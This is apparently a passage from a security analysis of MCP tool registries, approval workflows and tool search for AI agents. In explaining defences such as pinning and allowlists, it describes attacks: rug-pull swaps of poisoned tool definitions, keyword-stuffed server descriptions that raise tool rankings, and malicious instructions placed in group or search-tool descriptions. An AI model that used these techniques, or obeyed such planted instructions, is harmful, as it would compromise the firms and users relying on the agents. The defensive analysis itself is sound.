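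Since early 2026, publishers have had a similar power to mark one version or all versions of a server as active, deprecated or deleted, and to add a message of up to 500 characters. GitCode (2026) hosts a copy of the registry's code that includes this change. It helps an honest publisher who finds a flaw in an old release. But anyone who can publish under an account can also change a status back to "active", so a thief who takes over the account could undo the warning.

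A deleted status is also ambiguous because it may mean that moderators found malware or that the publisher renamed the product. A firm that sees it should suspend the server and find out why the status changed.

Most users never contact the official registry directly. Model Context Protocol (2025) intended it as a source for other catalogues, including private ones inside companies, and those catalogues have to pick up each removal themselves. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that they copy the data about once an hour, though the registry's availability isn't guaranteed. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date but lets them decide whether to drop deleted servers.

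By default, the registry leaves deleted servers out of its full list, but it includes them when a catalogue requests only the changes since a certain time. A catalogue that copies the full list must therefore treat missing servers as deleted, because it will miss deletions if it only adds and updates entries.

In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a GitHub discussion among people working on the registry, a member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's package index, warned that the speed of a takedown would depend on how often the slowest catalogue checks for changes. A maintainer replied that the registry hosts no code, so npm and similar indexes are responsible for removing malicious packages, but agreed that the registry probably needed some way to handle removals centrally. Relying on the indexes is reasonable for packages, although removing a package from npm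 doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. It doesn't work for remote servers, because they have no package to remove.

Some catalogues watch for changes more actively. PolicyLayer, which lists about 32,000 servers, claims to check npm every ten minutes, connect to remote servers every hour, and run a new scan when a version or tool list changes. If this works as described, it could detect changes to the code or tool list sooner. A remote server that changes only its behaviour, like `find_invoice` in the example above, would probably go undetected. PolicyLayer's record also can't stop an agent unless the firm's client or gateway acts on it.

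Clients generally don't seem to act on removals. mctx's *When a Server You Use Is Deleted*, a help page from another catalogue, explains how to remove a deleted server by hand from Claude Desktop, Cursor, Codex and other clients. A user who doesn't read the notice will stay connected if the server is still running. Portel's *MCP Registry API*, the notes for a small open-source client, calls the registry's status field "not useful" because every server was marked active. The notes appear to date from before publishers could change the status, but a client that assumes every server is active would ignore a deletion today.

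A firm's own allowlist is more effective. The firm can check the public registry for deleted servers every hour, suspend any that its agents use, and have its clients or gateway enforce the change. The firm still needs its own sources of warnings, since the official registry's policy is to keep listing servers with known vulnerabilities.

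## What is lost when agents cannot discover tools freely

The number of re-approvals covers only half of premise 6, which also includes the work that agents can't do because the tool they need isn't on the list.

### The case for open discovery

Suppose an employee asks an agent what invoice 2026-0417, issued in Norwegian kroner, was worth in euros on its issue date. The agent can fetch the invoice with `find_invoice`, but nobody at the firm thought to approve a tool for historical exchange rates. With open discovery, the agent could search a public index, connect to a currency server and answer within a minute or so, but with a closed registry it has to stop.

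Nobody can foresee every such request, and no review team can read everything on offer. Vaughan's *MCP Registry Description Drift*, which summarises Bharti's study, reports that the official MCP registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in 89 days, an average of about 170 more a day.

Open discovery also delivers fixes sooner, because a corrected tool description doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. Setup is easier too. A person at home, who has no colleague to review definitions, can connect to a server by pasting in its address.

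Little is known about how often an approved catalogue lacks the right tool, but one small test comes from the payments company PayPal. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes SCOUT, a system that searches more than 2,000 tools on servers that PayPal's administrators have approved. The catalogue had no suitable tool for four of the 49 requests tested. Two asked for a screenshot, one for the text of a web page and one for a page from a Confluence wiki. These are common kinds of tool, so an open index would probably have supplied them. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the true share of unmet requests could be much higher or lower than 8%.

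### How tool search works

Advocates of dynamic discovery also point out that loading every tool definition in advance is wasteful, because a model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything.

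The software may also resend the definitions on every turn of a conversation. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) estimates the total by multiplying the number of turns by the combined length of the definitions. With 30 turns and 120 tools of 395 tokens each, the total is about 1.42 million tokens. This figure is calculated, not measured. Providers can make repeated text cheaper by caching it, but the cached text still takes up room in the context.

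Tool search avoids most of this by loading a definition only when the model looks for it. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes the following steps:

1. The developer's application sends every full definition with the request and marks the ones to hold back.
2. The model's context starts with only the search tool and a few tools that the agent uses constantly.
3. The model writes a search, either as a text pattern or in ordinary language.
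4. Anthropic's software compares the search with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments. It returns up to five matches by default.
5. The software adds the full definitions of those matches to the context.
6. The model chooses a tool and writes a call as usual.

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a version in which the model sees the name and description of each server or group of tools from the start and uses these to choose which group to open. An application can also run the search itself and return the tools it finds.

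SCOUT combines two searches, one for matching words and one for similar meaning. Each search produces a ranked list of tools, and a tool gets $1/(60+r)$ points from every list in which it appears, where $r$ is its rank in that list. SCOUT then ranks the tools by total points. A tool that ranks second by words and tenth by meaning scores $1/62+1/70$, or about 0.030. A tool that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores only $1/61$, or about 0.016.

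The search by meaning helps when people use the wrong name for something. One test request was to send a Slack message, but PayPal uses Microsoft Teams. No tool description contained the word "Slack", so a keyword search found nothing, but the search by meaning found the Teams tool.

### What tool search saves

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues' *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) also report token savings. Their figures are hard to compare because some count only the tokens in tool definitions and others count every token an agent uses.

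| Source | Tools searched | Tokens saved | Effect on choosing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | More than 50 | 85% of the starting context | Accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 36 servers, 250 tasks | 47% of all tokens | Accuracy stayed the same |
| Saha and colleagues | Over 2,000 | 99% of definition tokens | The right tool came first in 38 of 45 searches and in the top five in 43 |
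| Mudunuri and colleagues | 121 | 99.6% of definition tokens | The top three included a relevant tool in 97.1% of searches |

OpenAI's 47% figure is the best guide to what a firm would save, because tool definitions are only part of what an agent reads. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Tool search improved accuracy much less for Anthropic's newer model than for its older one, and not at all for GPT-5.4, so the benefit may be shrinking as models improve. Anthropic still warns that Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50.

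Search does badly when a task needs several tools at once. In Mudunuri and colleagues' test, the top three results contained only 59.6% of the relevant tools. Returning ten results raised this to 90.6%, but about three-quarters of those results were irrelevant. The paper also reports the same 99.6% saving for one result and for ten. Ten definitions out of 121 are about 8% of the total, so the figure for ten can't be right unless those definitions were unusually short.

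Search also takes time. SCOUT's searches averaged 572 milliseconds, and 5% took more than 936 milliseconds, although the design target was for 95% to finish within 500.

### Searching an approved catalogue

All the results in the table come from searches of a known set of tools, and none required an agent to connect to a stranger's server. A firm with a closed registry can therefore get nearly all the measured benefits of dynamic discovery, but it gives up access to unreviewed tools.

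SCOUT has an allowlist but no pins. A scheduled job looks for servers that have changed, fetches their new definitions and adds them to the search index without human approval. An approved server could therefore swap in a poisoned tool definition (a rug pull), and agents would find it after the job's next run. To prevent this, the job should compare each new definition with its pin and keep a changed tool out of the index until a reviewer approves it.

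A client connected to SCOUT receives a tool list with only two entries, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. It gets the definitions of the 2,000 tools behind them later, in search results. If the client hashed its tool list, the hashes would still match even if those 2,000 tools changed. An "always-allow" permission for `execute_tool` would also cover every tool in the catalogue. The gateway therefore has to check the pins and permissions of individual tools, both when it returns a definition and when it runs a call.

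An application that supplies the tool definitions itself when using Anthropic's search can check all the pins before it sends the request. OpenAI lets an application run its own search, and the results can include tools that weren't in the original request. OpenAI advises developers to validate these definitions and expose only trusted ones. Checking the pins before returning the results to the model is a good way to do this.

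Pinning the tool definitions isn't quite enough, because other text affects which tools the model finds:

- **The server's description.** SCOUT's index includes it alongside each tool's own text, but it isn't part of the tool definition, so a hash of the definition doesn't cover it. An operator could add words such as "invoice", "refund" and "payment" and move all of the server's tools up the rankings without causing a mismatch. Anthropic advises honest developers to use the words that users would use, and an attacker can follow the same advice.
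- **Names and descriptions of groups.** In OpenAI's design the model reads these before any search, so a malicious instruction there could work even if no tool from that group ever loads.
- **The search tool's own description.** SCOUT's is labelled "REQUIRED FIRST STEP" and tells the model how to proceed. Whoever can edit it can steer every agent that uses it.
- **The index.** The registry should build it only from approved text and record which model computed the meanings, because a different model can reorder the results.

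A server's new tools should also stay out of the index until someone reviews them. Vaughan reports that servers in Bharti's study increased their number of tools 248 times and decreased it 17 times.

Filtering search results can't replace the allowlist. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes an agent that starts with no outside tool definitions and finds tools by keyword search, but it can also load a registered tool by calling its full name. A firm that filtered only the search results would miss those calls.

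### How agents cope when servers change

A pinned definition can also stop fitting a live service. The closest evidence is MCPEvol-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026. They took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and wrote 201 tasks, most of which needed several servers. A language model then edited the servers' code in up to five rounds, using eleven types of change drawn from the histories of real servers:

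| Level | Types of change |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool, replace one, remove one, or add one and rewrite related descriptions |
| Parameter | Add optional parameters, change the limits on values, remove parameters, or change parameters and the description together |
| Description | Rewrite the tool's description, its parameters' descriptions, or both |

Twelve models tried the tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. Another model graded how well they completed each task on a scale from 1 to 10:

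| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The stronger models mostly scored worse, while some weaker ones stayed at about the same, lower scores. Mistakes in planning and in interpreting results rose by about a third. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by almost a full point, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81 points. Removing tools or parameters made little difference. The figures for each type of change are rough because the researchers divided the effect equally when a server had several types.

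A well-meant edit to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. In one example, a tool for finding train tickets originally accepted the name of a city or station. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between only two stations and missed trains that used other stations, and its score fell from 10 to 5. A pin would have flagged this edit, but a reviewer looking for malice would probably have approved it. Running a few typical tasks before approval would be more likely to reveal the problem.

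Agents in the benchmark always saw the new definitions, and the changes were supposed to keep old calls working, so it doesn't test an out-of-date pin. The results are better evidence about agents that accept updates freely, which can get worse at their jobs even without an attack. A pinned local package avoids this because its code and definitions stay the same until the firm upgrades. An allowlist of individual tools also keeps the model from seeing newly added tools, which caused the largest drop.

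When a remote service changes a pinned tool, a client that rejects the change loses the tool until it is re-approved. A client that keeps giving the model a stored copy of the old definition may send calls that no longer work. A stale pin on a remote tool is therefore a serious risk to reliability, even when the operator is honest.

A firm that freezes a local package can also miss improvements to it. Liu and colleagues ran 86 tasks on 50 older versions of real servers and found that scores were 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. They treat this as confirmation that changes confuse agents, but it could equally mean that the newer servers were better.

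Remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 of them on the hosting platform Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. This is a point in favour of open discovery, since an agent that can search freely may find a replacement when an approved server goes down. A firm can get some of that benefit by approving two servers for each important job.

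### Delays, workarounds and control

The remaining costs are plausible, but good measurements of them are scarce.

Waiting time depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from request to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests a reviewer can handle in a day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle four a day takes half a day on average if two arrive, two days if 3.5 arrive and five days if 3.8 arrive. A team that looks efficiently busy can thus be very slow, and a small amount of spare capacity shortens the wait a great deal.

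Long waits for tool approval encourage people to work around the allowlist. An employee with a deadline can paste an invoice into a personal chatbot, where the firm has no allowlist, no pins and no record. Approving harmless requests quickly probably prevents more of this than a stricter block.

The firm can also look for missing tools before people complain. SCOUT logs how many searches return nothing, which gives reviewers a list of candidates. The log will miss some gaps, because a search by meaning can return the nearest substitute when the right tool is missing. When the researchers asked for a Confluence page, SCOUT returned a tool for a different knowledge base, and they counted this partial match as a success.

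A registry moves approval fatigue from users, who approve calls in the middle of their work, to reviewers, who see one harmless change after another. That is an improvement, but a careless approval now affects every agent. A firm can measure the problem by occasionally putting a known bad tool definition in the review queue and checking whether reviewers catch it.

Whoever runs a registry also decides what every agent can do and can favour their own products, and an outage can stop the agents' work. AWS's gateway comes with ready-made connections to Salesforce, Slack, Jira, Asana, Zendesk and ServiceNow. These are convenient, and AWS has already selected which functions to include, but they also give well-known companies an advantage. A firm can change operators more easily if it keeps its own copies of the definitions, hashes and review notes.

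Small publishers are at a disadvantage even if the operator is fair, because reviewing a server takes about as long whether two people want it or five hundred. A five-hour review would work out to 36 seconds per user for a tool with 500 users, but two and a half hours per user for a tool with two. Firms could reduce the time per user by sharing reviews, although a mistake in a shared review would affect all of them.

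### Five arrangements and the same invoice

The question about the invoice in kroner shows what each arrangement offers. The firm has approved `find_invoice` but no tool for exchange rates.

| Arrangement | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Open discovery | The agent finds a currency server and answers within a minute or so | A poisoned definition can make the agent send invoices to a stranger |
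| Open discovery with scanning | The agent answers almost as fast, unless the scanner wrongly blocks the server | The scanner misses a disguised instruction |
| Search within a pinned catalogue | The agent reports the amount in kroner and requests a new tool | The employee waits, or works around the list |
| Unreviewed tools in a sandbox without credentials | A separate agent looks up the rate, and the main agent does the conversion | The rate is wrong |
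| Fixed tool set | The agent reports the amount in kroner, and the employee looks up the rate | People have to do any work the tools don't cover |

The danger of open discovery depends heavily on which model the agent runs. Scanning helps modestly, but it misses too many attacks to replace a review.

The sandbox does best on this task because the private part of the question is easy to separate from the public part. The main agent reads the invoice with the approved tool and passes only the two currencies and the date to a second agent, which has no access to passwords, private files or the firm's other tools. Ordinary software then accepts a single number from the second agent and rejects anything else, so a malicious server can't pass instructions to the main agent. The server can still return a false rate, but comparing it with a second source should reveal the error.

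Running an unreviewed tool in a sandbox without credentials wouldn't work if the employee had asked the agent to check the invoice for unusual contract terms. The tool would need the invoice itself, and the sandbox can't protect data that the firm puts into it. For such a task, the pinned catalogue is better, and waiting for a review is reasonable.

A personal assistant should normally search a pinned catalogue that its provider maintains, because it reads mail and calendars and its user has neither the time nor the knowledge to review tool definitions. The user is then limited to the tools the provider has chosen, so it helps to add a sandbox where the assistant can try other tools on unusual questions that need only public information.

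Coding agents need a wider range of tools, and developers constantly try new ones. Tools that can change the real project or use its passwords should come from a pinned catalogue. Developers can try everything else in a disposable sandbox that holds a copy of the code. If the code is secret, the sandbox also needs strict limits on its network connections, or the copy could leak.

An agent that moves money should have a fixed tool set, with pinned definitions and, where possible, pinned packages on the firm's own machines. It probably needs fewer than ten tools, and Anthropic recommends doing without tool search for a set that small. If a payment needs a tool the agent doesn't have, a person should make the payment.
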